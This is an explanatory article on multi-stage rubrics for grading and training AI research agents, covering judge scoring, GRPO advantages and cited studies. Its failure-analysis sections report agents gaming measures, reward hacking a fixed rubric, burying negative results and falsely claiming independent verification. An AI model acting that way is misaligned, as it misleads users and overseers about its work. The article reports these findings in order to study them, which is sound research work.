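# Multi-stage rubrics for evaluating and training agents on long tasks

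## Background: how a rubric becomes a reward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a search engine and uses the results to choose its next action. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading work, usually with a weight for each criterion. A multi-stage rubric has different criteria for different parts of one long task, such as the agent's plan and its final report. Researchers use these rubrics to measure how well agents work. Mostly since 2025, they have also used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

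Rubrics came to be used in training because many tasks have no answer key. A program can check a sum against the right answer or run code against its tests, but it can't tell whether a report on public transport is sound, so a reader has to grade the report. Training needs far more grading than people can supply, so a second language model, called the judge, usually reads the work and decides whether it meets each criterion in the rubric.

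### A research agent at work

Suppose that a town council asks an agent whether the town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. (This example is fictional, including the scores below.) Developers call an agent that handles this sort of question a deep research agent. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes one as a language model with search tools whose four possible actions are to think, call a tool, cite a source or answer. It keeps taking actions until it answers.

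A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of what the agent writes and does in one attempt, along with every tool result it receives. A step is one turn, such as a single search. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls the number of steps a task requires the task's horizon, and treats it as a property of the task rather than of the agent. The bus question might have a horizon of forty steps.

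A stage is a run of steps that share a purpose. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) divides a research agent's work into Plan, Research, Review and Answer stages. The bus question fits these stages well. In Plan, the agent works out what the council needs to know (purchase prices, charging equipment, the length of the routes) and lists what a good report would contain. In Research, it searches, compares each result with the plan and revises the plan if necessary. In Review, it matches the evidence to its list and outlines the report. In Answer, it writes the report with citations.

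The list that the agent writes for itself in Plan is a planning rubric. The judge grades by a separate scoring rubric. Li and colleagues never use the planning rubric for scoring, because an agent that wrote its own scoring criteria could make them easy to meet.

### The rubric score

A scoring rubric for the finished bus report might have four criteria, the last of them negative. The table shows how a judge might grade four attempts.

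| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the lifetime costs of diesel and electric buses | +5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Checks battery range on the longest route in winter | +3 | no | no | no | no |
| Ends in a clear recommendation | +2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Misquotes a figure from a source | −4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

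The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the report meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. In the notation of Shao and colleagues, slightly simplified, a report *y* on a question *x* scores

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k \, J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k* and $J_k(y)$ is the judge's verdict: 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0 if it does not, and in their version 0.5 for a partial success. For attempt B that gives (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3. "Meeting" a negative criterion means committing the fault, which is why B loses four points for its misquotation.

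The denominator excludes the negative weight so that a faultless report scores exactly 1. Scores can fall below zero. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, one of the older search agents in Shao and colleagues' comparison averaged −13 out of a possible 100.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead phrases each fault as a positive criterion, such as "avoids misinformation", and divides by the sum of all the weights. This changes the scores. If the fourth criterion became "quotes every figure correctly", with a weight of +4, a blank page would earn 4 points out of 14 because it misquotes nothing, while under the first formula it earns none. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses the first formula to test research agents on *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 expert-written criteria, about 26 for each task.

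All these numbers depend on the judge's verdicts. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists the known weaknesses of language models as judges, including biases toward long answers and toward their own. Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for these biases than a request for an overall score, but judges still disagree. *Autorubric* (2026) compared judges on rubrics for research agents and found that they gave the same verdict on a single criterion 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth. In the bus rubric, one changed verdict on the cost criterion would move a score by 0.5. A single verdict matters less in a longer rubric, but a small difference between two scores is weak evidence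 that one report is better.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Although the bus rubric above is detailed, it produces an outcome reward because the judge reads only the finished report. A process reward depends on intermediate work, such as the plan or the choice of searches. A stage score is a process reward that the judge gives to one whole stage, using criteria for that stage.

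Outcome rewards give less information about an agent's work as tasks get longer. An agent may research the bus question well for thirty-nine steps and spoil the report in the fortieth, or do the reverse, and receive the same reward either way. *ProCredit* (2026) argues that this single number hides how far the agent got and when it got there. Chen, Wang and Qu found the same criticism throughout the 1,547 papers they surveyed. One person sorted those papers, largely by keyword rules, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how much information is lost.

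A process reward can also catch good results that come from bad work, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call "spurious reasoning" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. For example, an agent might correctly recommend electric buses after reading only one manufacturer's brochure. A judge given only the recommendation will reward the agent and so reinforce its poor research.

Process rewards take more work, however. Someone has to label individual steps, pay for a strong judge to read them, or train a separate model to score them. *TRACE* (2026) warns that such a model's scores may drift away from the correctness of the final answer. This drift is the serious problem for rubrics, because an outcome reward at least measures what the user asked for.

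### From score to training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores and does not require an example answer to copy. The agent makes an attempt, a judge or a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the model so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time.

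But a score is high or low only by comparison. A 0.5 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict the score and compares the attempt with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the work on rubric rewards uses in some form. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and compares each with the rest of its group. For attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, it computes

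$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of attempts in the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result $A_i$ is the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

As a group, the four bus reports have rewards of 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.1 for D. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34 for A, −0.45 for B, +0.45 for C and −1.34 for D.

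GRPO then applies that one number to every token the agent wrote in the attempt. Text returned by tools is excluded because the agent did not choose it. Every token of attempt A becomes somewhat more likely, including those of any pointless searches. In attempt B, the agent misquoted a figure in the last stage, so even the tokens of a good plan become somewhat less likely, along with all the others. Other versions distinguish between parts of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, with each token's advantage built from the scores of the steps that end at or after it, and Li and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each stage.

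Now suppose that all four reports score 0.5. Every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The advantage is then zero divided by zero, which software in practice treats as zero. No token becomes more or less likely, so the model learns nothing from the four long attempts or the judge's scores, whether the reports were equally good or equally bad.

This happens often when the reward is pass or fail. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) show in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* attempts get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a hard task with a 10% success rate and groups of eight, 43% of the groups are wasted, nearly all of them because every attempt failed. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University,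 discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. That step, the last added to the recipe, raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

A graded reward is another remedy, and it is one of the main arguments for using rubrics in training. Bansal and colleagues at the investment firm Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Only 6.5% of groups had any variation in reward when the reward was pass-or-fail, compared with 44% when it combined a rubric with a graded measure of retrieval. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the groups still gave the model nothing to learn from. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that a graded reward "almost always" gives the members of a group distinct values.

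The same arithmetic applies to each criterion. All four bus reports compare lifetime costs, so each gets the same five points, and subtracting the mean removes them. None checks the range in winter, so that criterion has no effect on this update either. These are the two heaviest positive criteria in the rubric, but everything the model learns from the group comes from the recommendation and the misquotation.

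Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If three reports score 0.5 and the fourth scores 0.6 because it gets half a mark for a vague recommendation, the fourth report's advantage is +1.73. That is more than attempt A earned by beating its group's mean by 0.3. Judges disagree too often for half a mark to justify such a large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards questions with little variation in scores. It also describes the drawback of removing the division, which is that questions the model rarely gets right then count for less, even though they may be worth learning from. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean without dividing.

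### Rubrics as Rewards

Reinforcement learning on language models traditionally took its reward from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer instead. Such checks are harder to exploit, and Wolfe credits them with much of the recent progress in reasoning. Gunjal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to medicine and science questions requiring free-form answers. For each of about 40,000 prompts, a language model wrote a rubric using a reference answer. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded 16 responses to each prompt against the rubric, and the researchers used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on the grades.

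They compared this with having the judge score each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so part of the 31% may come from learning what that particular judge scores highly. This concern doesn't apply to the much smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, because its questions are multiple-choice.

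The best method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark. The weighted sum came second, and Gunjal and colleagues call it easier to interpret but "brittle".

A second experiment, which trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, shows more clearly where the gain comes from. Training on marks from a judge with no rubric or reference answer gave a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a model-written rubric with no reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%. Rubrics written with access to the reference answer reached 35.9%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics. So both the rubric format and the expert knowledge that goes into it help.

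Gunjal and colleagues say they did not test tool use or agents. Each of their rubrics graded one finished response and stayed the same throughout training. There is reason to relax both conditions for a research agent.

### Two ways for criteria to change

Criteria can change between the stages of one attempt because the agent does different work in each. In the Plan stage, the judge might check whether the agent has identified that it needs the length of the longest route. In the Research stage, it might check whether the agent found a reliable figure, and in the Answer stage, whether the report uses that figure correctly.

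Criteria can also change during training. Early on, perhaps half of the bus reports compare lifetime costs, and a criterion about costs separates the better half from the worse. A thousand updates later, every report compares them, so the criterion no longer separates the reports. A sharper one, such as whether the comparison includes replacement batteries, would separate them again. A second reason to replace criteria is that a model can learn to satisfy the judge without doing better work. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write short fiction against a fixed rubric, its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model showed no consistent improvement.

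Either change can occur without the other. A trainer could write a rubric for each of four stages and never revise them. Shao and colleagues keep revising a rubric that grades only the final answer. Li and colleagues make both changes, keeping a store of criteria for each stage and updating it during training.

The two changes also cause different problems. When the criteria change between stages, a criterion may reward work that doesn't help the council, such as a long, tidy plan that produces no useful result. When the criteria change over the course of training, scores from different months may not be comparable. Comparisons within one group remain fair whatever the criteria are, because the judge applies the same ones to every attempt. But if the criterion about replacement batteries takes over the cost criterion's five points, and attempt A never mentions batteries, the same report's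 score falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

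## Why the criteria must differ between stages

The agent does different work in each stage of the bus question, so the signs of good work differ too. A good plan anticipates issues that aren't mentioned in the question, such as range in winter. It contains no findings yet, so a criterion about accurate quotation wouldn't apply. In the research stage, a good agent runs specific searches, changes direction when the results are poor, and stops at a sensible point. Li and colleagues therefore give their judge a different question for each stage. The judge assesses whether the agent understood the problem (Plan), searched effectively and adapted (Research), honestly audited its readiness to write (Review), and produced a good report (Answer).

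An agent can handle the same gap in the evidence well in one stage and badly in the next. If it notes in the Review stage that it has found nothing reliable on the winter range of electric buses, but then recommends them for the longest route without mentioning the gap, it has reviewed its work well and written a bad report. A single mark for "handling of missing evidence" would have to average the two.

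A grade for the final result alone cannot separate a lucky guess from careful work. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. One agent guesses 1755, another identifies the university and then looks up the year, and both get full marks.

### Where research agents go wrong

If the stages fail differently, the difference should appear in records of what agents did. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 attempts by running three models in two agent frameworks on 465 questions. They divided each attempt into spans, short runs of steps with one local aim, and labeled each span as one of eight stages, from planning to finalization. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the full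 record.

Only 2.9% of retrieval spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of decision-making spans, in which the agent settles on an answer, and 51.8% of finalization spans. The kind of error also differed by stage. Agents searching for information tended to look among the wrong set of candidates. When they verified sources or wrote the final answer, they more often made claims that their evidence didn't support. Around decision-making, they misread or skipped conditions in the question.

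The percentages depend on how Wang and colleagues define an error. They count a span only if the agent commits to something mistaken or unsupported that affects its answer, so failed searches and tentative hypotheses don't count. This almost guarantees a low percentage for retrieval, because agents rarely commit to anything while they search. It also raises the percentage for finalization, because a final answer that repeats an earlier mistake counts as another error. The low figure for retrieval is therefore no reason to grade Research less carefully. A better argument for separate criteria is that the kind of error changes between stages.

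A mistake can occur long before its visible symptom. In one attempt in the collection, the agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions. In its first span, it settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship without checking most of them. Several spans later, it used the winner's first professional year to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the simpler judging set-ups flagged this later error but missed the premature choice that led to it. A criterion for the early stage, such as "checks every condition before settling on a match", would have directed the judge to that choice.

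Nearly all the failed attempts (97.3%) contained at least one error, but so did 36.9% of the successful ones. Together with the overall error rate, these figures imply that about 500 of the 2,790 attempts reached the right answer despite containing an error. In one of them, the agent had to name an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported a match, but the record contains no searches to support its claim. The main agent then wrote that it had independently confirmed every condition. The essay title was correct. Wang and colleagues asked models to find errors in this attempt, and many found none.

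Reports fail in different ways from answers to short-answer questions. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 research reports into 14 types. Reasoning failures, which mostly occurred early in the attempt, made up 28.1% of the total, retrieval failures 33.1%, and writing failures 38.8%. The most common type was professional-looking but unsupported content (19%), followed by failure to gather enough outside information (16.3%).

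Retrieval looks much worse here than it did in the snooker and essay questions, partly because one figure is a share of all failures and the other is a share of retrieval spans. But the tasks also differ. A search that the agent never makes can't appear as a faulty span, but it still leaves the report missing information. Zhang and colleagues also found that thin retrieval and fabrication tended to occur together. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that an agent invents material in Answer because it found too little in Research. A judge that reads only the report would then penalize the fabrication but not the thin retrieval that caused it.

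*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of failures. The study tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 scientific research tasks, from the first idea to a written paper. A judge agent with access to the code, logs and data files reviewed all 800 attempts and recorded 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns. The table gives one frequent pattern from each of the study's six stages.

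| Stage | A frequent failure | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation and planning | Swaps the measure the task requires for one the agent can hit | 68.1% |
| Retrieval and synthesis | Searches too thinly | 54.9% |
| Execution | Writes code that doesn't carry out the method described | 72.1% |
| Analysis | Draws a conclusion that the method doesn't support | 77.5% |
| Writing | Reports success and buries negative results | 78.1% |
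| Self-review | Finds a critical flaw and leaves the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |

Many of these failures don't show in the finished paper. For example, a reader has to open the code to see that it doesn't match the method section. In 43.8% of attempts, the agent was right for the wrong reason. In one task, the agent was supposed to learn from training data how to solve a certain kind of equation. It noticed that the instructions gave the exact solution to one such equation, submitted that formula and never read the training data. Its error was close to zero, so it scored very well on the task's own measure.

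Most of the attempts in the self-review row would score well on a Review criterion based only on whether the agent found flaws in its own work, even though the agents went on to publish conclusions that their reviews had just undermined.

The judge's instructions required a section on every stage, and software sent back any analysis without enough coverage or depth, which could have inflated the judge's count of failures. But on 50 attempts that experts also labelled, the published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged slightly fewer failures than the experts did, and about 85% of its flags were correct. The experts had refined their definitions on the same 50 attempts, so agreement may be lower elsewhere.

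Fei and colleagues, however, trace most of the failures in the table, whatever the stage, to one deficit: the agents do not compare what they have written with what they found and then act on the difference. If that is right, it is a reasonable objection to four wholly unrelated lists, and the criteria could share a principle such as "the agent's claims match its evidence". They would still have to differ between stages, because a criterion narrow enough for a yes-or-no verdict has to specify what the judge compares. In planning, the judge compares the chosen measure with the task; in execution, the code with the stated method; and in analysis, the conclusion with the results.

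### The value of knowing the stage

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for stages. They start from the fact that an agent deep in a long task may act on a compressed record of what has happened so far, which may not show which stage the agent is in.

Suppose the agent's summary of the bus task is "six sources found, winter range uncertain", and this summary occurs equally often in Research and in Review. The agent can search again or start writing. The value of each action is how good the final result will be, on average, if the agent takes that action and carries on. The values below are invented.

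| Action | Value in Research | Value in Review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search again | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Start writing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

An agent that doesn't know its stage has to respond to the same summary the same way in both stages. Its best choice is to search again, which is worth 0.65 on average. An agent that knows its stage can search in Research and write in Review, for an average of (1.0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95, which is 0.30 higher.

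The theorem states this in general form. Let *h* be the full history at some decision point, *c* the agent's compressed summary of it, *z* the stage and *a* an action. Let *U*(*h*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* at that point. Li and colleagues compare

$$V_{\text{flat}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[U(h,a) \mid c]\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{stage}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[U(h,a) \mid c, z]\Big]$$

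where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. In $V_{\text{flat}}$, the agent averages over the stages and then picks the best action. In $V_{\text{stage}}$, it picks the best action for each stage, and the averaging comes afterwards. $V_{\text{stage}}$ can never be lower, because an agent that knows its stage is free to ignore it.

$V_{\text{stage}}$ is strictly higher only if some summary occurs that is compatible with two stages that have no best action in common. If the value of writing in Review were 0.2 instead of 0.9, searching would be the best action in both stages, and knowing the stage would be worth nothing. The same is true if the summary already reveals the stage, for example because it contains a finished outline of the report.

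Li and colleagues fairly describe this in their appendix as a value-of-information result. Extra information never hurts someone who always chooses the best action, and it helps whenever it would change the choice. The same proof would work for the number of searches remaining, or any other fact that affects what to do next. Language models don't always choose the best action, so the theorem doesn't establish how much a real agent gains from stage labels. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote better reports when they prompted it to work in their four stages than when they used a looser format. But the four-stage prompt also requires a planning rubric and a review, either of which could account for the improvement.

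More importantly for rubrics, the theorem does not prove that stage-specific grading helps. It concerns what the agent knows about its stage and includes no judge or criterion. Someone could accept the proof, label the stages clearly for the agent, and still reward only the final report.

A similar argument applies to grading, but only against crude criteria. If a judge applied the criterion "looks for further evidence" to every step, it would reward the right action in Research and the wrong one in Review. An agent that learned to satisfy it would search in both stages and average 0.65. The criterion "takes the most useful next action" suits both stages equally well, and a capable judge might apply it sensibly without a separate list for each stage. Experiments are needed to show whether judges can do this.

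### ARCO: new criteria for every step

ARCO, by Tian and colleagues, is the most direct experiment and the source of the Tokarev example. It goes further than stage criteria by generating new criteria for every step. A rubric model reads the question, the trajectory so far and the agent's latest action, then writes three short criteria for that action and scores it on each from −1 to 1. The step's score is the average of the three. An early search might be judged on whether it targets the right person, a later one on whether it supplies the missing link, and a final answer on whether the evidence supports it and the format is right.

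Tian and colleagues first trained the rubric model on examples. GPT-4o-mini made the attempts, and the stronger GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and scores for them. The researchers chose a fairly weak agent because a nearly perfect one would have produced too few bad actions for the rubric model to learn from. They then trained the agent and the rubric model together, under a rule that the step scores in each attempt should add up to the outcome reward. For the first few passes through the data, the agent learned from the outcome reward alone, to give the rubric model time to catch up.

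The agents (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) and the tasks were both small. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are collections of questions that require two or more linked facts to answer, as in the Tokarev example. The agent could make up to three searches, or six on MuSiQue, and each search returned one passage from a handful supplied with the question. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 questions from each collection for training and 500 for evaluation. They report exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

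They compared ARCO with six other kinds of reward. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher use only an outcome reward for the correct answer. Three methods have a fixed judge grade the whole trajectory against a rubric: RaR, the method of Gunjal and colleagues, writes the rubric in advance; CARMO writes it after seeing the attempt; and RLER, from Shao and colleagues, revises it during training. AgentPRM scores each step but has no written criteria. These are the exact-match scores with Qwen3-4B:

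| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up only) | 35.4 | 60.8 | 23.2 |
| Outcome: Search-R1 | 39.4 | 63.4 | 24.8 |
| Outcome: R1-Searcher | 41.0 | 62.0 | 26.0 |
| Trajectory rubric: RaR | 38.0 | 61.4 | 26.6 |
| Trajectory rubric: CARMO | 34.8 | 59.4 | 22.2 |
| Trajectory rubric: RLER | 32.2 | 61.0 | 24.4 |
| Step scores, no rubric: AgentPRM | 38.6 | 62.0 | 25.8 |
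| Step rubrics: ARCO | 42.8 | 65.2 | 27.4 |

ARCO had the highest exact-match score here and in all three comparisons with Llama. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. None of these leads is convincing on its own. With 500 questions, chance in the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about two points. Tian and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint, a saved version of the model, using the same questions on which they report its score. This inflates the scores of all the methods, probably most for those whose scores vary most between checkpoints. Still, ARCO's lead in all six comparisons is harder to dismiss than any single result.

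Across both models, the trajectory rubrics scored below both outcome-reward methods in 17 of 18 comparisons, and in five of those they left the agent worse than it had been after the warm-up. Tian and colleagues conclude that adding a rubric isn't enough if the judge still reduces the whole attempt to one score. That may be so, but the comparison favored the methods that used the exact answer. These questions have exact answers, so the outcome reward was almost perfectly accurate, and a judge's opinion of the trajectory could easily be a poor substitute. ARCO's step scores also incorporated the exact answer, through the rule about their sum. Gunjal and colleagues and Shao and colleagues developed their rubrics for work that no program can check, where this kind of outcome reward isn't available.

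The comparison between ARCO and the trajectory rubrics also changes several things at once, because ARCO grades steps, writes new criteria for each and keeps training its judge. An ablation, in which the researchers remove one component and train again, is more informative. In the most relevant one, Tian and colleagues replaced the new criteria with three fixed ones that applied to every step. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B, exact match fell from 42.8 to 38.0. Removing written criteria altogether and letting the model score steps directly gave 39.8, so in this case criteria that weren't tailored to any step did worse than no written criteria.

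The other differences are smaller. With the same model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the fixed criteria lowered the score by 1.4 points but still did better than no criteria. On MuSiQue, F1 was almost the same with fixed criteria (35.61) as with the full method (35.55). When Tian and colleagues varied the number of criteria per step from one to nine, HotpotQA scores ranged from 40.6 to 42.8 with no clear trend, which gives a rough idea of how large a difference must be to mean much. Only the 4.8-point drop is much larger than this 2.2-point spread.

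Tian and colleagues also removed the earlier trajectory from the rubric model's input, so that it wrote criteria from only the question and the current action. This lowered exact match by 0.2 to 1.8 points. A likely reason for the small loss is that every action in these tasks is either a search or a final answer, so the current action is enough to show which kind of step is being graded.

The ablations don't compare ARCO with two fixed lists of criteria, one for searches and another for final answers. That comparison would isolate the effect of matching criteria to the stage. If the two fixed lists did as well as ARCO, writing new criteria for every step would be unnecessary. The existing ablation shows that using the same three criteria for everything can be a poor choice, at least on HotpotQA, but it doesn't show how finely the criteria need to vary.

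In pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, the correct attempt had the higher final-answer score 82–87% of the time, but the higher search score only 58–65% of the time, where 50% is chance. The weak link between search scores and outcomes could mean that the search scores are mostly noise. It is not necessarily a fault, because an agent can search well and still answer wrongly, and a search score that only predicted the outcome would add no information. Tian and colleagues do consider it a fault and blame the rule about the sum, which fixes the total but not how it is divided among the steps.

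None of this automatically applies to open-ended research. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) treats fact-finding and report writing separately because agents fail at them differently. When agents look for a specific fact, they mostly make errors in searching and local reasoning. When they write reports, they may also fail to reconcile conflicting sources, rely too heavily on the first source they find, or lose track of the task as material accumulates. The bus report gives an agent many more opportunities to make these mistakes than a task with three searches and a handful of passages. It also has no exact answer against which to check the step scores.

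## Dividing a task into stages and writing criteria for each

A judge can grade the stages of an attempt separately only if it can tell where each one starts and stops. Li and colleagues therefore have the agent put each stage between a pair of named tags, like those in HTML. The agent's instructions specify what has to go inside each pair.

### The contents of each stage

In the Plan stage, the agent thinks freely and then writes a plan with three parts. The first analyzes the question: what the user asks for, what the user needs but hasn't mentioned, and how hard the task is. The second is the planning rubric, which lists the facts the answer needs, the connections it should draw between them and the mistakes it should avoid. The third is a search strategy, which should include fallbacks if the question is hard. For the buses, the agent might plan to look for winter range figures from towns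 that already run electric buses and, if it finds none, to look for independent tests. It must then run its first search and may not answer in this first turn, even if it already knows the answer.

After each search in the research stage, the agent compares the evidence so far with its planning rubric and decides whether to keep searching. If a result overturns one of its assumptions, it can rewrite the plan, including the planning rubric, before the next search. For example, an agent that learns that the depot's power supply can charge only four buses at once could add the cost of a new connection to its list. The format allows the agent to revise its plan only during this stage.

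In Review, the agent writes an outline with a main thesis, a list of sections and a note of which sources belong where. In Answer, every nontrivial claim needs a source.

The agent must end every turn with either one tool call or the finished answer, which keeps it from making up search results and continuing as though they were real. This also means that Review and Answer share a turn. After each search result, the instructions tell the agent to either search again or review the evidence and answer. They don't include a step for returning from Review to Research. An agent that realizes during Review that it never checked the price of replacement batteries can admit this in the report, but the instructions don't prompt it to look up the price. This is a weakness because the agents studied by Fei and colleagues often found a critical flaw in their own work and left the conclusion unchanged.

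### Teaching the format

Li and colleagues taught the format to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by training it to copy examples (supervised training). Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the examples by working through about 13,000 research questions, with real searches between its turns. It was given one set of instructions for the first turn and another for later turns, so that it would plan carefully instead of rushing to an answer.

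Gemini still broke the format often. It answered easy questions from memory, left out required sections or never properly finished the answer. Incomplete attempts alone made up roughly 15–25% of the total. The researchers threw these away, along with attempts in which two searches in a row had failed. They kept attempts that recovered from a single failed search, so the smaller model could learn to recover too. That left 10,744 examples. Training skipped the search results in them, so the model learned to write plans and searches but not to reproduce the results.

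Most of these filters check form, so an attempt with all the right tags and a mediocre plan would pass. At this stage, the small model therefore learns to imitate Gemini's plans, whether or not they are good. Criteria for the content of a plan are added only when reinforcement learning begins.

### Planning rubrics and scoring rubrics

The agent writes its planning rubric before searching for anything, and the judge writes the scoring rubric after comparing all eight attempts at the same question.

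Suppose one agent's planning rubric for the bus question lists only purchase prices. The agent looks them up and checks off every item in its Review. Another agent lists prices, winter range, charging and the power supply, and finds evidence on all but the last. If each agent were scored against its own list, the first would score higher, and training would reinforce the narrower plan. Scores within a group also couldn't be compared, because each attempt would face different criteria.

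However, the judge reads the planning rubrics and may borrow from them. If one of the eight agents mentioned the power supply, the judge can write a criterion about it and apply it to all eight. Li and colleagues instruct the judge never to reward an agent for following a weak rubric, lower the standard because a rubric is narrow, or penalize an agent for improving on its plan when the evidence calls for it.

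The judge looks for criteria that separate better attempts from worse ones, so the scoring rubric can easily omit an issue that none of the eight agents noticed. Permanent criteria from the training data offer some protection in the Answer stage, but the Plan, Research and Review stages have none.

### Tests of the structure alone

Li and colleagues compared their four-stage format with ReAct, a looser format in which the agent alternates between thinking and acting without named stages. Gemini's better results with the four-stage prompt were on DeepResearchBench, a set of 100 questions that call for long reports. The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on examples from the same teacher, one copy in each format, and the four-stage copy did better. They then trained both copies with 600 reinforcement learning updates in which the judge scored only the final answer. The four-stage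 copy improved more from its own starting point than the ReAct copy, whose gains were small and unstable.

In the last result, the four-stage model learned more from an outcome reward. That is a reason to organize the work into stages even when only the report will be graded. But because the judge gave no stage scores, the result can't show that stage criteria add anything.

The comparison doesn't show that the stages themselves caused the improvement either. Li and colleagues suggest that the structure helps the agent explore and makes it easier to assign credit during training. But as in the prompting test, the planning rubric could be responsible instead, perhaps because it reminds the agent what a judge is likely to look for. Training a third copy with the four tags but no planning rubric would help settle this. The comparison also used only one training run per format.

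The overall gain from supervised training doesn't show how much the structure helps either. With the researchers' search tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 33.9 across four benchmarks before this training and 49.2 after it. Imitating a much stronger model in any format would probably have produced a good part of that 15.3-point gain.

### Dividing by parts

A rubric can divide the finished product into parts instead of dividing the attempt into stages by time. PaperBench, an April 2025 benchmark on which agents try to replicate research papers, does this with a tree of weighted requirements. Broad requirements branch into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to grade as pass or fail. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents control their own running time, includes PaperBench among its tests and describes the result as a replication score from 0 to 1.

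A tree for the bus report might give costs 50% of the weight, range 30% and charging 20%. Costs might then branch into purchase prices (40%), energy and maintenance (40%) and replacement batteries (20%). The batteries are worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the whole, so a report that gets everything else right scores 0.9. In general, the score of a requirement *v* is the weighted mean of the scores of its branches:

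$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \, s(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

where *c* runs over the branches of *v* and $w_c$ is the weight of each.

A tree makes the weights easier to choose. Its author has to decide whether batteries matter more than purchase prices, but not whether they matter more than charger locations. A tree also stops a part from gaining weight just because criteria about it are easy to write. Ten criteria on costs and two on range would make the score mostly about costs in a flat list with equal weights, but in a tree the ten would share the 50% already assigned to costs.

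Partial credit of this kind shows how far an agent got, but not whether that was far enough. *AgentTime* lists no success threshold for PaperBench. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which divides command-line tasks into subtasks that a program can check, sets one at 0.95. Across 17 models, an average of 6.4% of runs reached that threshold, and the best model reached it in 28.3% of runs. The average run cost $10.80 and lasted 89 minutes, and agents often ran out of time with part of the work done.

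### Building the parts from evidence

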